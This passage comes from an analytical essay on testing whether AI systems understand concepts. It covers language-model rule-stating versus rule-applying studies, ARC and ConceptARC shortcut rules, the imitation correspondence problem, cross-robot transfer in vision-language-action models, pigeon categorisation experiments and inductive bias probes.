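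The doubled figure is not a valid lower bound. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, successfully spoils every copy, and makes mistakes only in marking, on 31 per cent of the answers. The true rate of mistakes is then 31 per cent, but the supposed lower bound is 62 per cent. Doubling would make sense if the model always guessed when it didn't know, but the result would then be an estimate that depended on that assumption.

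A tendency to say yes could also produce a high score. A model that approved everything would misjudge every spoiled copy and score 1.00, however well it could use the concept elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.86 on this procedure but only 0.09 on incoherence, which is hard to explain if both measure its grasp of concepts.

### Defining and applying since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original tests on the 32 concepts with 2026 models. Several later studies have used other methods to test the gap between stating a rule and using it.

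Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *CORE* that GPT-4o could correctly restate a theorem about which fractions can solve an equation, but wrongly answered a question in which the numerator and denominator were swapped. They also gave smaller models multiple-choice questions about mathematical concepts, then repeated them with the options in three new orders. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3 per cent of the questions correctly in the original order, but only 45.9 per cent correctly in all four orders.

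Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to shallow shortcuts. But some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right four times instead of once. If the model had an independent 74.3 per cent chance of being right each time, it would have been right all four times on only about 30 per cent of the questions (0.743⁴ ≈ 0.30). Its actual score lies between that and the 74.3 per cent it would have kept if the order had made no difference, so it was probably consistently right on some questions and inconsistent on others. Training also affects the gap. Gao and colleagues trained models on questions tied to particular concepts, in some versions adding a short reminder of the concept after every attempt had failed. The models improved on textbook exercises even without reminders.

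Newer models can have trouble recognising a correct definition. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with a falsified version of each. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 25 per cent of the correct definitions. GPT-5.2, which was tested with and without extended reasoning, rejected 84 per cent of them without it. Most of the models also rejected at least 90 per cent of the false definitions, largely because they rejected nearly everything. With correct and false definitions weighted equally, accuracy ranged from about 56 to 69 per cent.

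Some of these were probably false failures. The printed prompt has a slot for the definition but not for the term it defines. One definition describes a variable that sets how a neural network is built and trained, and anyone would hesitate to call it correct without knowing that the term is "hyperparameter". The falsified definition of "standby redundancy" described spare parts as idle until a failure occurs, without specifying that the failure must be in a primary part. GPT-5.2 accepted it and supplied the missing detail in its explanation. Ejaz and colleagues rightly count this as an error, but the model made it because it knew what the term meant.

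An invented concept makes it harder for a model to rely on a memorised definition. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described everyday events in worlds with different laws of physics. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the rules, write them in a usable form and make predictions from them. They succeeded at all the steps in 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world.

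In the most complicated world, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong by reverting to real physics. When Zhang asked them to review their own work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. Physics students who have just learned an unfamiliar theory might well revert to real physics too, so this mistake isn't necessarily unique to models. Zhang also ran few trials.

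### The closest thing to a rerun

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) applied the framework to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tasks for each rule. A model had to write the rule as a computer program, judge five examples, produce an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The program takes the place of the definition and is a much stricter requirement, because the researchers can run it on hundreds of grids.

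They tested two open models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, along with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 400 public puzzles, the models solved between 63 and 89 per cent in the usual format but passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on only 1 to 8 per cent. The rates for passing all five are lower partly because there are five tasks to pass instead of one. Yet every model passed all five more often than its separate scores would predict if the tasks were unrelated. Gemini, for example, did so on 58 per cent of the public puzzles, compared with a prediction of 40 per cent.

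The usual format also gave a misleading ranking of the models. Kimi solved the fewest public puzzles, 63 per cent compared with MiniMax's 73 per cent, but it passed all five extra tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

Beger and colleagues stress that, on the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another task, its answer agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time. The low figure is not very surprising, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct rule. It is more useful to know how often such mistakes happened, which can be calculated for three of the tasks from the counts in the study.

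| Per cent correct after a correct program, all five models | Judging examples | Producing an example | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public puzzles | 93 | 84 | 90 |
| New puzzles | 81 | 60 | 70 |

The gap between stating a rule and using it therefore still existed in 2026. It was small on the public puzzles, which the models may have trained on, and considerable on new ones. The new puzzles are the better test, but the lower row is based on only 128 correct programs, 60 of them from Claude. Calling every example faulty would have been correct about 71 per cent of the time, which makes 81 per cent less impressive. Beger and colleagues mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, and they didn't measure how often people who can state a rule break it.

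On the new puzzles, people's wrong answers fooled the models most often. The models accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of them, a far higher rate than for most computer-generated errors. Some of these answers may fit another rule that is consistent with the demonstrations, but many presumably come from people nearly getting the intended rule right. An examiner can therefore still use human mistakes to write difficult questions for machines, even if they don't cover everything a machine might get wrong.

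Beger and colleagues also checked whether passing each task once reliably showed that GPT-5.4 had mastered a rule. They took 20 public puzzles on which it had passed all five tasks, leaving out the simplest rules, and tested it ten more times on each. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Its programs, however, kept giving the same results on up to 10,000 further grids. The model had written down the right rule but didn't always follow it, so running the program would have been more reliable than asking the model.

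Varying the questions helped a little. On those 20 puzzles, one question of each of the five kinds exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for five questions of a single kind. Most of the difference came from the task of producing an example. Without that task, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. This modestly supports testing performing and recognising together instead of asking more questions of one kind. It doesn't bear on transfer to another body, because all five tasks used the same coloured-grid environment.

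## What success in a different body shows

To say that a second robot has applied the same concept as the first, we have to decide what counts as doing the same thing. This is easy with cups, because the red cup either ends up in the gap or doesn't. It is harder when a legged robot jumps and someone tells a wheeled robot to do the same. Researchers who study imitation call this the correspondence problem. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn build on work they began in 1998 and describe the problem in a way that covers animals, robots and software.

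### Posture, action or effect

An imitator can copy a demonstrator's posture, actions or effect on the world. The choice matters even between two people. If someone facing you raises their left arm, you could raise your left arm or, like a mirror image, your right. If they carefully unwrap a chocolate, you could copy the unwrapping, or just tear the paper to get at the chocolate. An imitator whose body is less like the demonstrator's has to invent more. Dolphins that copied human trainers wiggled their pectoral fins to match a person's waving forearms, and used their tails to match the person's legs.

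Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence by two sets of pairs. Φ pairs the states of one agent with those of the other, where a state includes both the body and its surroundings. Ψ pairs sequences of actions, so a single hop could match ten turns of a wheel. The two sets have to fit together:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ

Here xs is the state the first agent reaches by carrying out the actions s from state x, and yt is the state the second agent reaches by carrying out the actions t from state y. Agents that start in matching states and take matching actions must end in matching states.

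Since different bodies rarely match perfectly, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also measure the mismatch by adding up the differences at each of k stages:

mismatch = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ

Each d compares the agents' states, their actions or both. If it ignores states, only the movements count. If it ignores actions and there is just one stage, only the end result counts.

They and a colleague tried this out with chess pieces, whose "bodies" differ in the moves they can make. Suppose a queen goes from c1 to c4, then to e4, then to e7, and a bishop has to copy it from the same starting square on an empty board. If only the final square counts, the bishop can match the queen by going through g5. If all three squares count, it can't, because c4 and e4 are light squares and the bishop can only reach dark ones. At best it can stop one square away from each, for a total mismatch of two squares. If the moves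 themselves count, the bishop fails on the first move, because it can't go straight up the board.

The same choice arises when a legged robot jumps over a box and an instructor tells a wheeled robot to do the same. The wheeled robot can't match the posture, because it has no legs to bend. To match the action, it would have to push itself off the ground, which most wheeled robots can't do. But if it only has to reach the far side of the box, it can drive round, and a judge would have to give it the full score for a jump.

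That judge couldn't distinguish "jump" from "go around", since both end on the far side of the box. Adding a stage at which the robot must be directly above the box separates them. The wheeled robot then fails to jump, but it might well recognise the difference between a jump and a detour when another robot makes one, so it would be a mistake to treat its failure as a failure to understand the word.

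"Go around" is easier to transfer because it describes a path relative to an object, and legs and wheels can follow the same curve. Nobody who says "go around the box" means a particular way of stepping, though a judge could still require a match to the legged robot's steps. Choosing what must match is therefore partly deciding what the concept is.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn emphasise that an observer makes this decision. They imagine a bird that learns to copy a dog whistle. A person listening would hear nothing and couldn't judge the copy without the right equipment. They add that a designer can either build a correspondence into a machine, as Mordatch did when he matched dots to a robot's surroundings by hand, or leave the machine to learn it. In the later paper *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues used recordings of a human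 demonstrator to generate actions for different robots, and varied the measure of what counted as the same effect.

### Concepts from pairs of pictures

A year after PixelWorld, researchers at Vicarious published a more ambitious test of transfer, *Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2019). They taught concepts to a computer with pairs of simple pictures showing a table before and after a change. In one pair, red and green shapes start out scattered, then the red ones are stacked on the right and the green ones lined up along the bottom. The computer had to infer the rule and apply it to new scenes, including real objects that a robot could move. The pictures showed only the effect, and nobody demonstrated any movements, so the computer had to find its own way of producing it.

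Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues represent each concept as a short program for a specially designed simulated computer. This computer has an eye, a hand, a memory for the objects it has found and a "blackboard" on which it can imagine objects. Its 24 basic instructions include attending to objects of a certain colour and grabbing the object under the hand. To make the central object touch another one, for example, a program attends to the central object, moves the hand there and grabs it. It then attends to the other object and moves the hand towards it until the two objects collide.

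Some programs used the computer's parts in ways the researchers had not built in. One concept required the central object to move to the right edge and a second object to take its place. The program kept the eye on the first object's old position, then moved the second object to where the eye was looking. Another program arranged small circles in a ring by imagining a large circle and pushing the small ones against it.

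Finding such programs is difficult because there are so many possibilities. The researchers' own programs for all 546 concepts in the test had between 4 and 23 instructions. With 24 instructions to choose from, there are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, sequences of ten. The search could try a million programs in about ten minutes, so trying every sequence of ten would take roughly 1,200 years.

The search therefore begins with very short programs, which it can find by trying everything. From the ones that work, it learns which instructions tend to follow which. It then gives each longer candidate a probability,

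p(program) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x_{L−1})

where x₁ is the first instruction and x_L the last, and tries the most probable candidates first. Each round of solved concepts improves the probabilities for the next round. Neural networks also compare the before and after pictures to predict which colours and shapes the instructions should refer to. Without those predictions, the search solved only 150 of the concepts.

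With all this help, and a teacher who pointed to the places that mattered, the search found programs for 526 of the 546 concepts within 500,000 candidates and for 535 within 3 million. (The 3 million figure comes from the preprint by Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues (2018) and from Vicarious' *A Thought is a Program* (2019). The journal version gives 1 million.) The pointing helped most when the search budget was small. At 400,000 candidates, it raised the number of solved concepts from 148 to 524.

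Around five picture pairs were usually enough to learn a concept. The researchers then tested each program on 50 new pictures with different objects, sizes and backgrounds, and every program got all of them right.

In the preprint, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write that knowing the program for a concept "is equivalent to understanding it", because the program can turn a new "before" picture into the right "after" picture and can also check whether somebody else's pair of pictures fits the concept. The same program would then both perform and recognise the concept, as one energy function did in Mordatch's model. Their tests covered performing.

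### What the two robots added

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues ran five of the learned concepts on two robots, a UR5 arm and a Baxter. They varied the objects, the background and the number of distracting items on the table. The UR5 succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials and the Baxter in about 70 per cent. A robot also separated lemons from limes by running two concepts in sequence, because the search had failed to learn the whole task as a single concept.

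Most failures occurred when objects slipped from the gripper as the robot picked them up or put them down. The Baxter also had a blurry camera, a less effective gripper and imprecise movements. Because the Baxter more often failed to grasp objects, the researchers tried most of the variations on the UR5, so the two robots' success rates come from different sets of tests.

The setup also meant that hardly any of the failures could have been conceptual. The researchers arranged each scene so that the program would produce the right result in the computer's imagination before the robot tried it, so a program with the wrong rule for that scene would not have reached the robot. The success rates of 90 and 70 per cent therefore mainly measure how well the robots carried out a correct plan. The evidence that the rules were right comes from the earlier tests with pictures.

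The researchers also supplied a lot in advance. The vision system, which the company had developed earlier, separated objects from the background and identified their shapes and colours. A model of how objects behave predicted, for instance, that a sliding block would stop when it hit another. The 24 instructions already included attending, grabbing and moving. An interface for each robot converted positions in the simulated world into positions on the real table, moved the hand to the required point and opened or closed the gripper.

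The two robots were therefore almost the same body to the program. Each could take a picture, move its hand to a point, and grasp or release an object there. Engineers had solved the correspondence problem by matching effects, and had hidden the differences between the arms behind the interface. The system transferred a rule from flat drawings to fruit and foam blocks on a table without any robot having practised the task, but it never had to work out how to use an unfamiliar body.

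### Measuring the gain from transfer

A high success rate in a new body doesn't by itself show that anything carried over, because the robot might have done just as well without its earlier learning. A better measure is the difference that the earlier learning made:

gain from transfer = success with the earlier learning − success without it

Suppose a model learns "between" on one robot and then controls a second robot, which correctly places a cup between two objects in 70 of 100 trials. An otherwise identical model without the earlier learning succeeds in 20 of 100. The gain from the earlier learning is 50 percentage points. If a different pair of models scored 95 and 90 per cent, the gain would be only 5 points, even though both did better than the first pair. The gain can also be negative if habits learned on the first robot interfere with controlling the second.

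Even a large gain does not show what carried over. Success in a new body has at least three possible explanations, which require different controls.

The training data may already include this task on the test robot's body, in which case the robot is repeating something it has practised. To rule this out, researchers have to remove every recording of the task on that body before training, while keeping recordings of that body doing other tasks and of other bodies doing this task. They can then compare the result with a model trained only on the test robot's remaining data.

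An engineer may have supplied the mapping from one body to the other. To find out how much this helped, researchers could take the mapping away and let the machine discover it by moving its joints and watching what happens. If the machine then failed, that would show it had depended on the engineer's mapping, but not that it lacked the concept. A person who understands "between" still has to learn what each lever on a crane does.

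Finally, the concept itself may have carried over. The control is a model with just as much earlier training on the old robot, but on a different concept, such as "above". If this model succeeds in 45 of 100 trials, then 25 of the 50 points came from things that any training with cups would have taught, such as how to find and grip them, and the other 25 came from learning "between". With 20 trials per model instead of 100, a difference of 25 points could easily be luck.

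More than one of these explanations can be partly true. In *Beyond imitation*, for example, no training covered the pair, engineers supplied the mapping, and a rule carried over from the pictures.

### Several robots, one model

The Vermont group trained separate controllers for each simulated body, but laboratories now often train a single model on recordings from several kinds of robot. Such a model is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that is first trained on text and pictures and then learns to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

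Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one such model, which controls a two-armed tabletop robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo. It was trained on data from all three. To test transfer, the researchers gave a robot tasks they had recorded only on a different one. ALOHA's recordings, for instance, rarely involved reaching up and down a vertical surface, so they had it hang tools and tape on a wall panel, a task they had recorded only on the Franka arms.

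This test directly addresses the possibility that training had already covered the pair. The researchers also made the right comparison by training other versions of the model on one robot's data alone. Those versions did poorly on tasks recorded on other robots, while the full model did significantly better and often completed them. Charts show the results as success rates and "progress scores", which give partial credit.

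The success rates are a better guide than the progress scores, which can be high even when the robot fails the task. A robot told to hang a belt on a hook gets 0.8 out of 1 for picking up the belt and moving it towards the hook. A robot told to open the top drawer gets 0.8 for opening any drawer, so it can score well without applying "top", the only spatial concept in the instruction. The average for the Franka arms also doesn't measure only new skills, because the researchers included some easier packing tasks to see whether transfer would improve those too.

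How much the other robots' data helped depended on how much data the test robot already had. The humanoid had the least data of its own and gained the most from the other robots' data. ALOHA already had plenty, and adding the other robots' recordings did little for it until the researchers used a training method called Motion Transfer to bring out what the robots' movements had in common. That method helped the humanoid less, and the researchers suggest its body may be too different from those of the other robots.

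Skill in movement probably carried over here more than concepts did. A model trained on huge amounts of text and pictures has very likely been exposed to the idea of hanging something on a hook before it is shown a robot doing it, but ALOHA lacked experience of the movement. In *Beyond imitation*, by contrast, the rule was new and the researchers supplied the movements.

The system also uses separate models for performing a task and for some of the recognising. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 breaks a job into steps and determines when each is complete, while the action model moves the robot. A robot might therefore use one network to put a cup in the gap and another to report correctly that it was there.

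### From human hands to robot grippers

The company Physical Intelligence has tested transfer from a very different body. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) put cameras on people's heads and wrists and recorded three to five hours of video for each of several household tasks. They then trained one version of a robot model on the most similar robot recordings, and another on a half-and-half mixture of those recordings and the human videos.

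The test robots were already in the training data, but each test included something that only the human videos had shown. The last column of the table gives the gain from transfer in percentage points.

| Task | Shown only in the human videos | Score with robot data only (per cent) | Score with human videos too (per cent) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32 | 71 | 39 |
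| Tidying a dresser | The room used in the test | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53 | 63 | 10 |
| Sorting eggs | The rule of sorting by colour | 57 | 78 | 21 |

The largest gains are the weakest evidence that the robot understands a concept. The robot already had recordings of spice racks and dressers being tidied in other homes. The human videos came from the rooms used in the tests, so some or all of the improvement may have come from learning the rooms. To check this, the researchers could train another version on videos of people doing something unrelated in the same rooms.

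The eggs are a better test because the robot had learned to put them into cartons but had never had to sort them by colour. Without the human videos, it put them in either carton more or less at random, which would get about half of them right. After the usual correction for chance, its score rose from 0.14 without the videos to 0.56 with them. More varied robot training alone did not teach it to sort, so the rule probably came from the videos. The case would be stronger if a robot trained on videos of people sorting the eggs the opposite way also reversed the colours, because it would then clearly be using the rule it had seen.

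Engineers still supplied part of the correspondence between the human hand and the robot's gripper. They treated the palm, middle finger and ring finger as the equivalent of the gripper, and described the movements of both in the same way. They didn't estimate how far a person's hand was open, so the robot had to learn when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. Kareer and colleagues say they made no explicit attempt to align people and robots, which is true of the training method but less true of the data preparation.

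The human videos helped only when the model had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks and places. They brought no benefit when the model had no such training, or had only a quarter of the full variety. The benefit was clear at three-quarters or more, and it grew further when the earlier training included other kinds of robot. The researchers also found that human videos and robot recordings produced separate clusters of internal states when the model had little earlier training, but that these clusters overlapped when it had more.

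This overlap suggests that the model had learned to represent human and robot actions similarly, but researchers would have to alter that representation to find out whether the transfer depended on it.

Another of their experiments showed that the human videos had taught the model something about both what to do and how to do it. In the spice and dresser tasks, one part of the model chose the next step in words and another carried it out. Training only one part on the human videos worked less well than training both. When only the part that chose the steps had been trained on them, the robot sometimes put a necklace in the organiser even when correctly instructed to put it in the jewellery box. When only the part that moved the robot had been trained on them, the other part sometimes kept giving instructions to get a spice bottle that the robot had already picked up.

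Data from another robot helped in much the same way as data from people. For the table-clearing task, the researchers recorded 400 demonstrations on a UR5 arm and tested the model on a different arm. The model did better than with no extra data, but not as well as with recordings from the test robot itself.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence reported a harder transfer in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). A model that had learned to fold laundry on other robots folded a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e arms, which it had never been trained to use for folding laundry. The UR5e arms are much heavier and longer than most of the arms in the training data, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so copying the other robots' movements would not have worked.

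The model had therefore been trained to do laundry, but not with this robot. It may still have been trained to do other things with this robot, so the test separates the task from the body less completely than a test on a robot the model had never controlled.

A separate image model helped set the robot model's goals by drawing pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The robot model then produced the movements needed to get there. Mordatch's energy function similarly set a goal and left the movements to a planner. The idea of a half-folded sleeve could therefore come from the image model, which had learned from pictures and videos on the web, while the ability to handle cloth came from other robots.

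Ai and colleagues report that the model matched expert human operators who were controlling the same arms remotely and attempting the task for the first time. The operators certainly understood what folding a shirt was, so their score shows roughly what to expect from someone who has the concept but still needs to adapt to the body. It doesn't measure how much the model gained from the other robots, which would require a comparison with a copy trained without any examples of robots folding laundry. Such a copy would probably do very badly, but it would still have the pictures from the image model to guide it.

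In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls a robot's entire body and coordinates several robots. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a model that the company describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Better dexterity should raise a robot's success rate whether or not it has learned anything from other bodies, so comparing the new models' scores with those of older ones won't show how much transfer helped.

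According to a French news report, *Le nouveau modèle IA « Gemini Robotics 2 » de Google DeepMind*, the July model can adapt to a new machine within a few hours. If this involves further training on that machine, the training includes the new body, and the fair comparison is with a model that has the same few hours of practice but has never learned from another robot. Suppose the first succeeds in 80 per cent of trials and the second in 30. Experience with other robots would then have raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, and the company could repeat the comparison after each hour of practice to see how quickly the gap closes.

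## Right answers from wrong rules, and wrong answers from right ones

A score shows how often a system was right, but not which rule it followed. Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem because they can't ask their subjects what they were looking for.

### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck only at photographs with people in them. Pecking at these sometimes brought grain, and pecking at other photographs brought nothing. According to Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), the birds learned quickly and could also sort photographs they had not seen before.

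The new photographs matter because a pigeon could have memorised the old ones. But it could still sort new photographs by a simple rule, such as pecking at patches of skin colour. Researchers can test this by removing the suspected cue. If the birds sort black-and-white prints just as well, they don't need colour. Researchers who looked for trivial cues, such as brightness, found none that explained the birds' success.

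Herrnstein and Loveland at first took the pigeons' fast learning as a sign that they already had the concept of a person. Dittrich and Adam (2010) reply that birds may not see photographs as we do, since their lineage and ours split about 310 million years ago. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features. A bird that relied on five features that usually accompany people would do well with holiday photographs but badly with pictures that showed the features without people, or people without the features. Herbranson (2017) notes that when an animal succeeds with realistic photographs, it isn't always clear what it has learned.

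Pigeons have much more trouble when a picture offers few such features. In 49 sessions, they failed to learn to sort 80 drawings of a closed curve and a dot by whether the dot was inside the curve. They succeeded only after the experimenters coloured the inside red and then darkened it in stages until it matched the outside. Even then, they had limited success with new curves.

Adding a cue, like removing one, can reveal the rule behind a behaviour. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest, as if they understood the difference between dead and alive. But they will also carry out a live, struggling nestmate if someone dabs it with a chemical that dead ants give off. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), Allen and Hauser proposed experiments to test whether other animals' behaviour towards their dead rests on anything more like a concept.

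In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the philosopher Colin Allen later suggested studying how animals respond to their own mistakes. He holds that we have good reason to credit an animal with the concept of a tree if it can tell some trees from other things, can detect some of its own sorting errors, and sorts better as a result. For example, a pigeon rewarded with grain for pecking at pictures of trees might start to peck at a picture of a telegraph pole, look again, and stop before it could learn from the lack of grain that it was wrong. Allen argues that only an internal representation separate from the first impression could explain such a correction, and that we can reasonably call this representation a concept.

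Researchers can look for self-correction without relying on language, so the test is useful for machines as well as pigeons. The searching agent in PixelWorld did something similar when it left the broken container, although it learned nothing from the mistake. But an animal could also correct itself by checking one superficial cue against another, such as bark after shape. Self-correction is therefore better evidence of a concept than sorting alone, but researchers still need to find out what the animal is checking.

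### Puzzles grouped by concept

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied the same problem in machines, using the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. A solver may find a rule that works for one puzzle without having the concept behind it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore groups new puzzles by concept. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "top and bottom", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests. One puzzle about "inside" might involve recolouring whatever is in a box, and another deleting it. A solver that has the concept should be able to solve most of the puzzles in its group.

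The group also made the puzzles easy for people, so that a machine's failures would be harder to excuse. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people got 91 per cent right, the winning program from an earlier puzzle competition got 52 per cent, and GPT-4 got 25 per cent.

By 2025 the best models had caught up with people on these puzzles, at least when they received the grids as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined how the models did it. They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both as rows of digits standing for colours and as images, and asked each model to state the rule as well as produce the final grid. They then sorted the stated rules into three classes: those that captured the intended idea,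 those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a column. One person and Claude both stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration, even though the digits were arbitrary labels, but it gave the wrong grid in the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest digit, which happened to be right.

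The table shows results for models allowed to write and run code. The middle column covers all 480 tests, and its results for the text version come from combining the published percentages.

| Per cent | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 28 |
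| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 21 |

People, who saw images, produced the correct grid on their first try 73 per cent of the time. The earlier figure of 91 per cent allowed more than one try. About a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Leaving those aside, about 9 per cent of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule.

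In text, o3 beat Claude by more than 20 points on grids, yet the two models stated the intended rule equally often. About half of o3's lead came from carrying out intended rules more reliably, and the rest came from correct grids it reached by other rules. Judging the models' grasp of the concepts by their scores would have put o3 far ahead.

A single correct grid is also weak evidence that o3 had the intended rule. o3 produced the right grid about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule in text, and about 55 per cent of the time when its rule fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way. A correct grid therefore multiplied the odds that o3 had the intended rule rather than an unintended one by only 0.96 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7.

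Some shortcuts would give right answers even on a longer test. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, since the shapes on top hide parts of the ones below. This rule worked for the demonstrations and would have worked for all three test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape lay mostly uncovered.

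Whether a rule counts as intended is sometimes debatable. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini decided whether to erase a cell by checking whether it touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is close to what "outside" means. When four of the researchers independently judged the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

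People also had less opportunity to use the digits, because they saw colours. A person who read the same puzzles as rows of numbers might well notice that 8 is larger than 3, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They did run a small test of whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits, by replacing them with symbols such as "!" and "?" and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. On the first generation of the corpus, its score fell from about 79 to 65 per cent, averaged over two runs, and on the second from 23 to 15 per cent. Part of the fall may be because the model could no longer use shortcuts with numbers, and part may be because grids of punctuation marks are harder for it to read.

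### The puzzles in 2026

Scores on such puzzles have since risen quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in December 2026 and that the winner scored 91.25 per cent.

The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It replaces the before-and-after grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in its best run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

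A wrong rule has more chances to fail in a game than in a single grid, because the player can compare the result of each move with what it expected. The best systems make use of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves and record which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. GPT-6 Astra, when allowed to write code, wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This comes close to what Allen wanted to see in animals, but the checking applies to the rules of one game at a time, and ARC Prize points out that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals.

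More test grids per puzzle would also expose shortcuts. *ConceptARC at Scale* provides 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If success on each grid had been independent, a model with Qwen3.5-27B's score would have got all ten right on about 1 per cent of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So the models often had a rule that worked on all ten grids, but more often they had one that worked on only some or that they applied carelessly.

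The same researchers found that puzzles clustered in the models' internal states more by what the solver had to do, such as recolour or move something, than by concepts such as "inside". The models could still have represented those concepts, because internal states that cluster mainly by one feature can also encode others.

### Orbits without gravity

A system can also predict thousands of cases correctly without the law that explains them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses:

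F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows this law can also work out that doubling a planet's distance from its sun would cut the force between them to a quarter, and can apply the law to a moon or a falling apple.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which gives the model a little information about a new task and tests how it fills in the rest. The theory is that a system's guesses beyond its data reveal its assumptions about the world. The new task was to predict the forces on the planets. A model that relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples, but the formula that best fitted this model's predictions was a force law that made no physical sense.

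*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the model failed in this way even with as many as 20 billion tokens (small units) of training data, so a shortage of examples probably wasn't the cause. The paper looks for the cause in a model's built-in tendencies, which can favour fitting curves over finding the law behind them.

The probe is a kind of transfer test, with a new question about the same body. It seems to measure something useful, because models that did better on such probes also did better after further training on new tasks that relied on the same underlying rules. But a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. A model can therefore predict paths accurately without working out the mass, which it would need to calculate the force. A model that fails might also have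 represented something like Newton's law, but in a form it couldn't use for the new question after only a little extra training.

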